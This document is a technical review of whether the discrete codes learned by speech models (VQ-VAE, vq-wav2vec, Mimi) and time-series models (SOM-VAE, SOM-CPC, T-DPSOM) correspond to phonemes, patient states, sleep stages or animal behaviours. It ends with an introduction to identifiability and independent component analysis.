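In the 2017 experiment, the encoder produced one vector for every 640 waveform samples, or 25 codes per second, and the codebook had 128 entries. After training, van den Oord and colleagues labelled each code with the phoneme that most often accompanied it. These labels matched the spoken phoneme 49.3% of the time. Random codes would have scored 7.2%, the same as always guessing the most common phoneme.

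The model had thus learned codes that carry a lot of information about phonemes, without ever receiving a phoneme label. But the majority labels were wrong about half the time. Some of that error may come from reading each code in isolation, since a code's meaning can depend on the codes before it.

The same paper offers evidence that the codes leave out the speaker's voice. The decoder received the speaker's identity along with the codes, and when the researchers substituted another speaker's identity, the output had the same words in the new voice. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the codes may still contain traces of the original voice that the decoder ignores when it is given another speaker's identity.

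### More codes and better labels

Chorowski, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised speech representation learning using WaveNet autoencoders*, trained VQ-VAEs with different numbers of codes on 460 hours of audiobooks. Majority labelling uses the true phonemes to assign a label to each code, so they chose the labels on one set of recordings and scored them on another. This removes the automatic advantage in purity that large codebooks have.

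| Codes | Correct phoneme (%) |
|---|---|
| 256 | 58.6 |
| 512 | 61.0 |
| 1,024 | 61.9 |
| 2,048 | 63.3 |
| 4,096 | 63.8 |
| 8,192 | 63.9 |
| 16,384 | 64.3 |
| 32,768 | 64.5 |

Always guessing silence would have scored 16%. A network with the encoder's architecture, trained on phoneme labels, reached 80%, and one that didn't reduce the number of vectors per second reached 88%. The largest codebook has 128 times as many codes to name as the smallest and scored 5.9 percentage points higher. Chorowski and colleagues concluded that the best codebooks had too many codes to give each one its own meaning in practice.

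The gains from adding codes became small at around 4,000 codes. Chorowski and colleagues compare this number with the 5,760 units of a standard speech recogniser, which uses different units for the same phoneme depending on the phonemes next to it. The comparison suggests that many of the extra codes stand for variants of phonemes.

The input features and training method mattered more than the size of the codebook. The best models used audio features that leave out pitch. In early comparisons with 256 codes, such a model reached 52.5% phoneme accuracy, against 37.6% for one that took the raw waveform. The researchers also introduced "time-jitter", which randomly replaces a code with its neighbour during training, so that the decoder can't rely on particular combinations of successive codes. At 50 codes per second, this raised accuracy from 46.5% to 56.1%. The researchers tuned all these settings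 for phoneme accuracy, so they used labels to choose the model, though not to train it.

Chorowski and colleagues also provide some evidence about the effect of discreteness. They trained classifiers to predict the phoneme and the speaker's identity and gender from the latent vectors of a plain autoencoder, a Gaussian VAE and a VQ-VAE. With the VQ-VAE, accuracy fell to nearly 0% for identity and nearly 50% for gender, mostly at the quantisation step, while much of the phonetic information survived. The continuous models didn't separate phonetic information from speaker information as well. However, a VQ-VAE also differs from a Gaussian VAE because it adds no random noise to its latent variables, and the researchers say further experiments are needed to show which difference is responsible.

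### Predicting future audio instead of reconstructing it

A model can also learn codes by predicting what comes next. Zhou and colleagues compared a VQ-VAE with one such model, vq-wav2vec. In vq-wav2vec, an encoder and a codebook turn speech into codes, and another network summarises the codes so far. The model is trained to distinguish the true continuation from false ones. It doesn't have to reproduce the waveform, so it can drop details that don't help with prediction.

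The ABX test uses three short clips, such as two recordings of "beg" and one of "bag". The model makes an error if it represents one "beg" as closer to "bag" than to the other "beg". The best version of vq-wav2vec had an error rate of 12.7%, compared with 18.5% for the VQ-VAE. A phoneme recogniser trained on the codebook vectors had an error rate of 16.5% with the best vq-wav2vec and 19.3% with the best VQ-VAE.

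Zhou and colleagues conclude that prediction is the better training task, but the models differed in other ways. The VQ-VAE trained on 32-millisecond clips and vq-wav2vec on clips of about nine seconds. The best vq-wav2vec also represented each moment with a pair of codes from a list of 320, which allows 102,400 combinations. With a single codebook of 512 entries and the same nearest-entry rule, the ABX error rates were almost identical, at 18.4% for vq-wav2vec and 18.5% for the VQ-VAE. With a different rule for choosing codes, vq-wav2vec still had a lower error rate, at 14.8%.

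Neither test measured whether a person could name the codes, because the recogniser learned from phoneme labels how to use the codebook vectors, and the ABX test compared averages of those vectors. A plot of how often each vq-wav2vec code occurred with each phoneme is more relevant to that question. Many codes occurred mostly with one phoneme, and large numbers of them stood for vowels or silence.

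### Four measures that disagree

In *Discrete representations in neural models of spoken language*, Higy, Gelderloos and colleagues (2021) asked whether the choice of measure affects the conclusion. They tested a VQ-VAE and a model that learns to match spoken captions to images, each with codebooks of 32 to 1,024 entries. They trained each version three times and scored untrained networks as a baseline.

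Two of their measures, the clustering form of NMI and the accuracy of a classifier that predicts phonemes from codes, gave very similar results, as theory predicts for discrete codes. The third was ABX, applied to the code sequences themselves. The fourth was representational similarity analysis (RSA), which checks whether pairs of utterances with similar phoneme sequences also have similar code sequences. RSA scores fall if the codes also record other things, such as the speaker's voice, whereas a classifier can ignore them.

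The VQ-VAE's scores on NMI and the classifier changed little with codebook size, but its RSA and ABX scores got worse as the codebook grew. With the largest codebook, its ABX score was about the same as an untrained network's. The caption model scored better on NMI and the classifier with large codebooks but tended to score better on ABX with small ones, so the best codebook size depended on the measure.

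Part of the disagreement comes from clip length. ABX uses clips of three phonemes. If there are many codes, two recordings of "beg" may not share a single one, so they look as different from each other as either does from "bag". When Higy and colleagues calculated RSA on the same short clips for the caption model, the correlation between RSA and ABX rose from 0.16 to 0.93.

Higy and colleagues call the match between codes and phonemes "moderate at best". The highest NMI was slightly above 0.25 and the highest RSA about 0.3. Codebook size can't explain such a low NMI, although the clustering form of NMI penalises large codebooks. If phonemes have an entropy of 5 bits and a model uses 1,024 codes equally often, codes that always determined the phoneme would still score 0.67. The study also found that the trained VQ-VAE's codes carried information about the speaker, contrary to the impression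 from the earlier voice experiments.

### From predicting phonemes to being phonemes

Codes can predict phonemes without being phonemes. Similarly, a postcode predicts a region, but each region has many postcodes, and a list of postcodes doesn't show where one region ends and the next begins. If codes were phonemes, each phoneme would have one code, regardless of the speaker or the surrounding sounds.

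Most recent tests of this kind concern newer models. *Speaker-Disentangled Chunk-Wise Regression for Syllabic Tokenization* (2026) distinguishes two types of speech codes, known as tokens. Acoustic codes come from codecs, which compress and reconstruct audio much as the VQ-VAE does. Phonetic codes come from quantising the internal vectors of speech networks such as HuBERT and WavLM, which learn by filling in hidden stretches of speech. Phonetic codes align much better with language than acoustic codes do.

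Even phonetic codes do poorly when each phoneme may have only one code. *DiscoPhon* (Poli, Khentout and colleagues, 2026) tested this in twelve languages, using networks whose initial training included none of them. In one version of the test, a system has 256 codes, and the evaluator labels each code with the phoneme it most often occurs with. In the other, the system has as many codes as the language has phonemes, plus one for silence, and the evaluator finds the best one-to-one matching. Both versions use the correct phoneme labels to name the codes.

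On the six languages reserved for final testing, the best one-to-one system had a phoneme error rate of 120%, while the same network with 256 codes had a rate of 64%. The rate can exceed 100% because it counts extra phonemes as well as wrong and missing ones. With 256 codes, more than half of the errors were extra phonemes, because the code often changes in the middle of a sound. Poli and colleagues attribute the poor one-to-one results to the matching rule. They say that several codes represent common sounds such as "a", so the rule has to match some of these codes to rare phonemes that they represent badly.

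Other studies also find several codes per phoneme. The most favourable result is in *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training* (2025), where 250 WavLM codes clearly correspond to particular phonemes and rarely mix dissimilar ones, but there are still about six codes for each English phoneme. In *emg2speech* (2025), many HuBERT codes had the same most likely phoneme, especially for "t", "s", "n" and some vowels. A reader could handle this by giving several codes the same name, provided that the names still apply in new sentences.

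Saloev, Ballier and Pacquetet (2026), in *Probing the phon\*, representations of the Mimi codebooks*, found that the codes for a phoneme change with the sentence. Mimi is a codec that describes each 80 milliseconds of speech with eight codes, one from each of eight codebooks. The researchers studied the first codebook, which has 2,048 entries, using recordings of more than 50 speakers reading the same two sentences. On average, a code's most common phoneme accounted for 89% of its uses, but a phoneme's most common code accounted for only 39% of its occurrences. A typical phoneme was spread over about six codes.

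They then compared the codes for the same phoneme in the two sentences, using a measure of divergence that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 0.69 for no overlap. The average divergence was 0.61, compared with 0.14 when they shuffled the data between the sentences. For "s" and several other phonemes, there was practically no overlap, so someone who had learned the codes for "s" from one sentence would not have recognised an "s" in the other.

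The figure of 89% is probably too high as well. Each sentence supplied only about 2,000 codes in total, which is few for a codebook of 2,048 entries. Everyone also read the same words, so a code that marks one place in a sentence will look like a reliable sign of the phoneme there. The factor-form NMI was 0.84, but even randomly shuffled codes scored 0.22 for one sentence and 0.29 for the other.

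Saloev and colleagues also changed the codes and measured the effect with a speech recogniser. Replacing a single code in the first codebook left the word error rate at 49%, the same as for unaltered Mimi output. Replacing all the codes in that codebook with one constant code raised it to 70%. The test covers only eight sentences by one speaker, but it suggests that editing one code does not change one phoneme. The other seven codebooks also carry considerable phonetic information, which may compensate for the changed code.

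Intonation and voice affect the codes too. In *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens*, Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2025) altered the pitch, loudness or vocal tract length in recordings and compared the codes before and after. With HuBERT-type networks, the codes changed more when one word was emphasised than when the whole utterance changed by the same amount, so the same phoneme can get a different code because the speaker stressed the word. Onda and colleagues note that researchers had often assumed, without checking properly, that quantisation removes the speaker's identity, and they cite an earlier study that found it still accessible in the codes.

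Sequences of codes can also carry phonetic information that individual codes don't. Sadok, Hauret and Bavu (2025), in *Bringing Interpretability to Neural Audio Codecs*, examined BigCodec, which has a single large codebook and was not trained to align with phonetic codes. They used 100 HuBERT codes as a stand-in for the sounds of speech. On average, a BigCodec code coincided with its most common HuBERT code only 8% of the time, so a dictionary translating individual codes into sounds would have been nearly useless. But a network that read whole sequences of BigCodec codes identified the HuBERT code with 74% accuracy.

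Context doesn't always help this much. *PairAlign* (2026) describes two versions of a model that learns codes without phoneme labels. Majority labelling was right for 29% of the speech with the first version and 25% with the second, and a classifier that also used neighbouring codes did no better. The second version was slightly better at keeping each phoneme in one code, but a phoneme's most common code still covered only about 9% of it.

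Some claims of interpretability are about parts of a model other than its codes. Gopal, Anshul and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Disentanglement on Discrete Speech Representations for Noise-Robust ASR*, added a codebook of 1,024 entries to OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper. On noisy recordings, the share of wrong words fell from 13.7% to 2.5% in their best model. They describe the codes as smaller than phonemes but don't test them against phonemes. They interpret the quantisation residue instead, which is the continuous difference between the encoder's vector and the chosen codebook entry. A classifier trained with noise labels identified the type of background noise from this residue 98% of the time.

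Codec codes that match phonemes well have usually been trained to do so. SpeechTokenizer, another codec with several codebooks, is trained to make its first codebook imitate HuBERT. Mimi's first codebook is similarly trained to imitate WavLM, and *Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives* (2026) gives this as the likely reason for its strong phonetic content. On a standard collection of American speech, the factor-form NMI between codes and phonemes was 0.71 for SpeechTokenizer's first codebook and 0.28 for EnCodec's, which was not trained to imitate a speech model. Both codecs use discrete codes, so discreteness can't account for the difference.

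## SOM-VAE and the states of a time series

Speech researchers can check codes against the phonemes that linguists have already listed, but few other time series come with such a list. Doctors, for example, have no agreed set of states that an intensive-care patient moves through, though monitors record heart rate, blood pressure and many other measurements. Fortuin and colleagues designed SOM-VAE for data like these, with interpretability as their main aim. The model gives the whole system one code at each moment, arranges the codes on a two-dimensional grid so that neighbours are similar, and learns which code tends to follow which.

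### Self-organising maps

The grid comes from the self-organising map, or SOM, a clustering algorithm by Teuvo Kohonen that is much older than the VQ-VAE. A SOM has a codebook, and each entry also has a fixed place on a grid. For every data point $x$, the algorithm finds the nearest entry, called the winner, and moves it towards the point. It also moves the winner's neighbours on the grid, usually by less:

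$$e_u \leftarrow e_u+\eta\,N(u,w)\,(x-e_u).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $N(u,w)$ is 1 for the winner $w$ and smaller for entries further away on the grid. Suppose $x$ is (4, 0), the winner is at (2, 0) and $\eta$ is 0.5. Then the winner moves to (3, 0). If one of its neighbours on the grid is at (0, 2) and $N$ is 0.5 for neighbours, that entry moves a quarter of the way towards $x$, to (1, 1.5). The entries start at random positions, so grid neighbours are unrelated at first, but they become similar as they repeatedly move towards the same data points. If only the winner moved, the algorithm would be a form of k-means.

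Because its grid is connected, a SOM has trouble with data that fall into separate clumps. Fortuin and colleagues solve this with an encoder that closes the gaps between clumps before the SOM divides up the space. The map then fits better, but a reader would need those gaps to see where one state ends and another begins.

### The losses of SOM-VAE

SOM-VAE applies this idea to an encoder's outputs. As in a VQ-VAE, the code for an input $x$ is the codebook entry $z_q$ nearest to the encoder's output $z_e$. For a single moment, the loss is

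$$L=\|x-\hat x_q\|^2+\|x-\hat x_e\|^2+\alpha\|z_e-z_q\|^2+\beta\sum_{e\in N(z_q)}\|e-\mathrm{sg}[z_e]\|^2,$$

where $\hat x_q$ is the decoder's reconstruction from the codebook entry, $\hat x_e$ is its reconstruction from the encoder's output, and $N(z_q)$ contains the entries directly above, below, left and right of the chosen one.

The first term rewards codes that reconstruct the input well. It also lets a reader inspect the codes, because the decoder can turn each one into a typical example, such as a picture of a digit or a set of vital signs.

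The second term replaces the VQ-VAE's copied gradient. Copying works when the encoder's output is close to the codebook entry, but with only 16 or 64 codes the two are often far apart, so the gradient at one poorly approximates the gradient at the other. Decoding the encoder's output directly gives the encoder an exact gradient. This term helps training but doesn't itself make the codes easier to interpret. It may even make them harder to interpret, since it rewards the encoder for keeping details that no code can represent.

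The commitment loss, weighted by $\alpha$, pulls the encoder's output and the chosen entry together, so that a code's typical example resembles its members. The SOM loss, weighted by $\beta$, pulls the chosen entry's four neighbours on the grid towards the encoder's output, while the stop-gradient operator sg keeps the output from being pulled towards the neighbours. A code's position on the grid is meaningful because of the SOM loss, the only term that involves the grid.

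For time series, Fortuin and colleagues add a Markov model, which is a table of the probabilities $P(k\to j)$ that code $j$ follows code $k$. It comes with two more terms:

$$-\gamma\log P(k_{t-1}\to k_t)\;+\;\tau\sum_j P(k_{t-1}\to j)\,\|e_j-z_e(x_t)\|^2.$$

The transition loss, on the left, raises the probabilities of transitions that occur in the data. It trains only the table, because the choice of code is discrete and provides no gradient. The smoothness loss, on the right, lets the table influence the codes. For example, if the table gives a 90% chance of staying at code 10 and a 10% chance of moving to code 11, and the new encoder output has a squared distance of 1 from entry 10 and 4 from entry 11, the sum is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3. Training can lower this sum by moving the encoder's output towards entries that were likely to come next, which makes a noisy measurement less likely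 to change the code. Codes that last are easier to read as states. But the loss assumes that the system changes smoothly, and it applies the same penalty when a patient really does deteriorate suddenly.

### Where the gain on digits comes from

Fortuin and colleagues first tested the model without its Markov part, on images of handwritten digits and of clothing. Every method had 16 codes, and the scores are average NMI values over ten runs:

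| Method | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.541 | 0.545 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.409 | 0.517 |
| SOM-VAE with copied gradients | 0.436 | 0.444 |
| SOM-VAE | 0.594 | 0.590 |

The SOM-VAE paper credits the grid with the improvement over the VQ-VAE. However, SOM-VAE also trains its encoder differently, using a second reconstruction path. The version with copied gradients has the grid but not this path, so it helps separate the two changes. On digits it scored barely more than the VQ-VAE, whose average had a standard error of 0.065, and on clothing it scored less. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the second reconstruction path.

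A later experiment supports the same conclusion. Manduchi, Hüser and colleagues (2019) built *DPSOM*, a successor to SOM-VAE with 64 codes, which reached an NMI of 0.701 on the digits. When they removed the loss that creates the grid, the NMI stayed the same.

Huijben, Nijdam and colleagues (2022), in *SOM-CPC*, wrote their own version of SOM-VAE and came close to the original result on digits, with an NMI of 0.584. One of their first ten runs collapsed and performed extremely poorly, so they replaced it with an eleventh. They also cite the SOM-VAE paper as an example of reporting the models that performed best on test data, which can inflate the scores.

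To test the Markov model, Fortuin and colleagues made series of 64 frames in which one image gradually turns into four others, one after the other. The table that SOM-VAE learned during training predicted the next code almost as well as a table made afterwards by counting transitions, with a negative log-likelihood of 0.25 compared with 0.24 (lower is better). This suggests that the training worked, but a readable table doesn't require SOM-VAE, since anyone can also count the transitions between k-means codes.

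### The two lobes of the Lorenz system

The Lorenz system provides a time series with known states. Three equations describe it:

$$\frac{dX}{dt}=10(Y-X),\qquad \frac{dY}{dt}=X(28-Z)-Y,\qquad \frac{dZ}{dt}=XY-\tfrac{8}{3}Z.$$

The system switches between two lobes, centred at about (8.5, 8.5, 27) and (−8.5, −8.5, 27). Fortuin and colleagues simulated 100 trajectories of 10,000 steps each and defined the true state at each step as the lobe with the nearer centre. They gave SOM-VAE and k-means 64 codes each.

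SOM-VAE had a purity of 0.979 and k-means 0.956. Both are high because the task is easy for any method that divides the space into small regions. A point is nearer to the first centre exactly when $X+Y$ is positive, so the boundary between the two states is a flat plane. Most of the 64 regions will lie entirely on one side of the plane, and only those that straddle it cause errors.

The difference in NMI was much larger, at 0.577 for SOM-VAE and 0.249 for k-means, but it mainly reflects how many codes each model uses. Fortuin and colleagues use the clustering form of NMI, which penalises codes that make finer distinctions than the labels. Two equally common lobes have an entropy of 1 bit, and 64 equally common codes have an entropy of 6 bits. Even if such codes always determined the lobe, their NMI would be only 2 × 1 / (1 + 6) = 0.29, so k-means is close to the maximum for a model that uses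 all its codes evenly. To reach 0.577, SOM-VAE's codes can have an entropy of at most about 2.5 bits, the same as five or six equally common codes, so it must have used a few of its codes most of the time.

That helps a reader, who has fewer codes to name. But the reader would still have to work out that the codes form two groups, and which group each code belongs to. The table of transitions might reveal this if the codes of one lobe mostly lead to each other. Fortuin and colleagues scored the codes against lobes they already knew, and didn't test whether the table reveals the groups.

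Their main evidence for interpretability comes from a different comparison. They define interpretability as the similarity between the representation and the system's true state, and measure it by how much the codes vary over time. They cut the test trajectories into spans of 100 steps and calculated the entropy of the codes in each. The entropy is 0 if the code never changes and 1 bit if the system spends half the span in each of two codes. For the true lobes, it is 0 in every span without a switch and at most 1 bit in the others.

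They then drew histograms of these entropies. The SOM-VAE histogram resembled the one for the true lobes, with very low values for most spans without a switch. The k-means histogram had many high values, because the k-means codes changed as the system circled within a lobe. It looked more like the histogram for the system's raw position, which they had divided into unit cubes to calculate an entropy.

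Low entropy means the codes are stable, but they could still be wrong. A model that always gave the same code would have zero entropy everywhere. A model that used code 5 for the left lobe in one trajectory and for the right lobe in the next could produce the same histogram as a perfect model. The high purity rules out both failures, so the two results are good evidence that SOM-VAE's codes follow the lobes.

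The comparison also treats the circling within a lobe as noise that a good representation should ignore, but the Lorenz equations contain no randomness, and the exact position within a lobe determines when the next switch will come. Codes that leave out this position are easier to read but less useful for forecasting. The new trajectories that Fortuin and colleagues sampled from the learned table switched lobes slightly too often.

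### Intensive-care patients

In the medical test, nobody knew the true states. Fortuin and colleagues used hourly measurements from the eICU database, with 7,000 hospital stays for training and 3,600 for testing. They compared the codes with a physiology score that adds up how abnormal seven measurements are, including blood pressure, temperature and sodium. For each hour, the label was the patient's worst score over the next 6, 12 or 24 hours. These are the NMI values with 64 codes:

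| Method | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.041 | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| SOM-VAE without the Markov model | 0.041 | 0.038 | 0.035 |
| SOM-VAE with the Markov model | 0.047 | 0.044 | 0.042 |

Without the Markov model, SOM-VAE did no better than k-means. With it, the NMI was higher by more than the variation between runs, but still very low. As with the phoneme scores, the size of the codebook can't explain such low values. If the codes had an entropy of 6 bits and the patient's score had an entropy of 3 bits, an NMI of 0.047 would mean that knowing the code removes about 0.2 bits, or 7%, of the uncertainty about the score.

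The codes are more informative at the extremes. Fortuin and colleagues compared the most abnormal code with one from the middle of the map, and the scores of the two groups of patients over the next 24 hours hardly overlapped. Low sodium was more common near the left edge of the map and high potassium near the right. The map may therefore separate patients by type of illness as well as by severity.

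Fortuin and colleagues also traced two patients who started with the same code. One stayed in parts of the map with low scores and left the hospital in good health, while the other moved into parts with high scores and died. They suggest that doctors could judge a patient's risk by glancing at such a path. But they picked these two patients as an illustration, and no doctors took part. A proper test would give some doctors the map and others the usual charts, then compare how well each group predicts patients' outcomes. *Towards Explainable Deep Clustering for Time Series Data*, a 2025 survey, describes tracking patients across this kind of map as "a very intuitive explanation for clinicians", even without such a test.

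Clinicians did take part in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), which studies features instead of codes. A feature here is a quantity inside a medical prediction network, and each feature is active for only some inputs. A language model wrote labels for the features, and four clinicians with at least ten years of experience rated 30 of them from 1 ("completely wrong") to 5. Their average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40, but they agreed only weakly about individual labels, with weighted kappas between 0.11 and 0.47 (1 is perfect agreement). Low ratings often went to labels that named a specific cause, such as cardiogenic shock, when the variables couldn't distinguish it from other kinds of shock. The clinicians saw the same information as the language model, so their ratings measure how well the labels fit that information. The study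 didn't test whether the labels lead to better decisions.

### What the grid contributes

Fortuin and colleagues coloured each cell of SOM-VAE's map by the average future physiology score of its patients, and the high-scoring cells formed compact regions. They found no such regions when they drew k-means and VQ-VAE codes on the same kind of grid, and concluded that only SOM-VAE learns an interpretable structure. But k-means and the VQ-VAE don't assign positions to their codes, so their colours were bound to look scattered. The comparison confirms that the SOM loss puts similar codes next to each other, but it doesn't show that a k-means code is harder to interpret than a SOM-VAE code. One could also arrange the k-means codes on a grid by similarity afterwards.

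Manduchi and colleagues showed the effect of the layout by varying the weight of the grid loss in their model from 0 to 100. As the weight increased, neighbouring codes had increasingly similar physiology scores. The researchers report that the exact weight made no difference to how well the codes matched labels. So the model's designer can choose how orderly the map looks, largely without changing what the codes capture.

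The map's layout can also mislead readers. If the map is reliable, the two codes closest to an input should be neighbours on the grid. Huijben and colleagues tested this on sleep recordings and found that SOM-VAE's two closest codes were not neighbours in 24% to 31% of cases. A small change in the signal could therefore move the path across the map, and a reader would mistake this for a large change in the sleeper's state.

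A layout that works well can also help reveal factors that aren't discrete. *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* (2026) applied self-organising maps to answers from an international survey. In the Canadian data, one axis of the map correlated at 0.85 with a sensitive attribute of the respondents. A large autoencoder without a map reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none of its latent variables had a correlation above 0.34. The paper attributes the difference to the way the map learns and to its fixed grid. The codes here give a position along an axis, so they behave much like a continuous variable.

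### Successors with softer codes

Manduchi and colleagues extended their model to time series under the name T-DPSOM. It replaces the single nearest code with a probability for every code. If $\mu_j$ is codebook entry $j$ and $z_i$ the latent vector of input $i$, the probability is

$$s_{ij}=\frac{(1+\|z_i-\mu_j\|^2/\alpha)^{-(\alpha+1)/2}}{\sum_{l}(1+\|z_i-\mu_l\|^2/\alpha)^{-(\alpha+1)/2}}.$$

Nearby codes get high probabilities. One loss gradually concentrates the probability on a few codes, and another encourages the model to give high probability to the neighbours of a likely code too. A doctor could then see a shaded area on the map instead of a single cell, showing how uncertain the patient's state is.

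T-DPSOM also replaces the Markov table with an LSTM, a neural network with a memory, which predicts the next latent vector. On a larger selection of 98 variables from the eICU database, its forecasts of a stay's last six hours had a mean squared error of 0.0049, compared with 0.0081 for SOM-VAE. With 256 codes, its NMI with the current physiology score was 0.107, compared with 0.091 for k-means and 0.080 for SOM-VAE, so SOM-VAE lost its earlier advantage over k-means in this setting. With T-DPSOM, a reader can no longer look up which state tends to follow which, because the forecast depends on continuous vectors and the LSTM's memory.

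*Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records* (2026) assumes that a patient's condition changes continuously and, instead of using codes, trains a network to give the condition's rate of change at each moment. *EXCODER* (2026) classifies time series from VQ-VAE codes rather than the raw data, with each code standing for 25 time steps. It claims only that the codes "may facilitate interpretability" by reducing complexity and highlighting patterns.

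### Sleep stages

Sleep research offers a stricter test than intensive care, because specialists have an agreed list of states. They divide a night into 30-second windows and label each as wakefulness, REM sleep or one of three depths of non-REM sleep. Huijben and colleagues trained several models on unlabelled recordings of brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity, then compared the codes with the specialists' labels for seven people whose recordings were not used in training.

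Huijben and colleagues' own model, SOM-CPC, keeps the grid but drops reconstruction. Like vq-wav2vec, it learns by distinguishing the true continuation from false ones, a method called contrastive predictive coding (CPC). They argue that this favours slowly changing features, such as sleep stage, over high-frequency noise.

They named each code by its most common label in the training data and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The ranges cover different weights for the grid loss:

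| Method | Purity | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| SOM-VAE | 0.71–0.72 | 0.51–0.53 |
| SOM-CPC | 0.78–0.79 | 0.59–0.65 |
| CPC, then k-means | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| CPC, then a linear classifier | – | 0.68 |

Both SOM-VAE and SOM-CPC have discrete codes on a grid, so the difference between them must have another cause, most likely the training task. Plain k-means on the CPC features matched the sleep stages about as well as SOM-CPC did. The linear classifier, which learned from labels and used the continuous features directly, did slightly better than either, but this difference is uncertain because there were only seven test recordings, with a standard deviation of about 0.10 between them. Nothing in these results suggests that discreteness improved the match with sleep stages, though it provided a list of codes to inspect while losing little or no information.

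Huijben and colleagues left SOM-VAE's Markov model out of the sleep comparison but tested it on simulated waves whose frequency drifted over time. They tried 12 combinations of loss weights, and none predicted the frequency as well as the best SOM-VAE without the Markov model. In their main comparison, the path over the map was also less smooth with the smoothness loss, with an average step of 3.15 grid cells, than without it, with an average of 2.41. They attribute this to the difficulty of finding the right weights. The benefit that Fortuin and colleagues found on medical data may therefore depend on careful tuning, since they used 2,000 steps of automatic search to choose their settings.

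SOM-CPC's codes can also represent something other than the factor of interest. In a test with ten speakers, the model placed the recordings of two of them in two separate regions each, so someone who assumed that each region was a different speaker would have counted twelve. The regions corresponded to different chapters of an audiobook, and the researchers heard different room acoustics when they listened to the recordings.

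### Bees and mice

Animal behaviour has fewer agreed states than sleep, so researchers may want a model to propose them. In *BeeVe*, Hammami and Abdulaziz (2026) trained VQ-VAEs on up to five hours of sound from beehives, then inspected the codes to see whether they reflected the presence of a queen. The distributions of codes for hives with and without a queen differed strongly, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence between 0.61 and 0.69 in three training runs (0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap). The models assigned 13 to 16 different codes to sound from hives with a queen, but only 5 or 6 to sound from hives without one.

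The codes clearly carry information about these recordings, but it may not be about the queen. Recordings with and without a queen can also differ in hive, date or microphone position, and the divergence can't separate the effects of these differences from the queen's. There were four times as many recordings with a queen, which Hammami and Abdulaziz mention as a possible reason for the larger number of codes.

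Hammami and Abdulaziz also report three "sub-states" of hives without a queen. They found these by running k-means with the number of groups set to three, which would have returned three groups from any data. The largest group is the most convincing, because it contained about 57% of the sound in every run and a single code covered more than 97% of the group. In the other two groups, the share of the most common code varied between 42% and 91%. They write that their scores do not validate the states against the truth, and that only biological annotation could settle whether the states are real.

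For mice, researchers have labelled behaviours such as chasing and huddling frame by frame. The best-known discrete model in this field is Keypoint-MoSeq, which divides an animal's tracked movements into recurring "syllables". Li, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Visual Context Matters for Mouse Behavior Analysis*, compared it with other ways of grouping frames without labels. Their score is the macro F1, which averages accuracy over behaviours so that rare ones count as much as common ones:

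| Method | One mouse | Two mice | Three mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keypoint-MoSeq | 0.650 | 0.447 | 0.440 |
| Clusters of body positions | 0.579 | 0.388 | 0.360 |
| Clusters of hand-crafted features | 0.589 | 0.701 | 0.469 |

The syllables matched human labels better than clusters of body positions did. With two mice, however, clusters of features hand-designed for the purpose matched the labels far better than the syllables did. Simple baselines also compete well with continuous models. In *Self-supervised behavior encoders rarely beat a training-free baseline*, Chen (2026) summarised body positions and speeds over several time windows, and only one of seven trained encoders beat this summary when all the labels were available.

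*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) does not test whether syllables correspond to behaviours one to one. The researchers spent about 40 hours labelling 200 short clips with six behaviours, such as walking and rearing. Because the syllables "do not necessarily align" with human labels, they trained an extra network to translate one into the other, so the results don't show whether a person could interpret the syllables.

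Li and colleagues also tested whether VQ-VAE-style codes can serve as behaviours directly. They named each of the 512 movement patterns in their model's codebook by majority vote. On videos of three mice, the macro F1 was 0.172, because every code that mattered was labelled "huddles", the most common behaviour. Chases and two kinds of contact between mice scored zero. Grouping the output of the model's later layers into 50 clusters instead gave a score of 0.368. The researchers attribute the codes' failure to each code describing the movement of one animal at one moment, whereas a chase involves two animals and takes time. Combining two codebooks into 262,144 possible codes did not help, because each combination still described one mouse in one frame.

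## Whether factors can be recovered from data alone

The codes for beehive sounds may have reflected the queen, the hive or the microphone, and better recordings could settle which. But very different sets of latent variables can fit the same data perfectly, and then even unlimited data can't show which set matches the real factors. Identifiability theory is the study of when this happens. Factors are identifiable if the data, together with stated assumptions, determine them up to trivial changes such as the order of the latent variables.

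### Why independence is not enough

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the factors are independent, meaning that knowing one tells us nothing about the others, and searches for latent variables with this property. It recovers the factors if at most one of them follows a bell curve and each measurement is a weighted sum of them, as when several microphones record several people talking at once. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) explains that a sum of independent variables is usually closer to a bell curve than the variables themselves, so the factors are the combinations of measurements that least resemble a bell curve.

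An image isn't a weighted sum of its factors. Once the mixing can be nonlinear, there are infinitely many sets of independent variables to choose from. Suppose some images depend on an object's position and size, which are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. We can remix them in three steps:

1. Stretch each variable so that it follows a standard bell curve.
2. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees, which turns the values $a$ and $b$ into $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. As with the Gaussian prior of a VAE, rotation leaves the distribution unchanged, so the new values are also independent and follow bell curves.
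3. Squeeze each new variable so that it is spread evenly between 0 and 1 again.

| Position | Size | First new variable | Second new variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

The two rows differ only in size, yet both new variables change. A decoder can undo the three steps and then draw the same image as before. A model with the new variables therefore has the same prior and generates the same images as a model with position and size.

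The mathematician Georges Darmois found a more general construction in the early 1950s. For any two variables, it produces a third that is independent of the first:

$$g(\xi_1,\xi_2)=P(x_2<\xi_2\mid x_1=\xi_1).$$

This works like a paediatric growth chart. A child's height depends on age, but their height percentile among children of the same age does not. The first variable can be any mixture of the factors, because a percentile calculated this way will always be independent of it.

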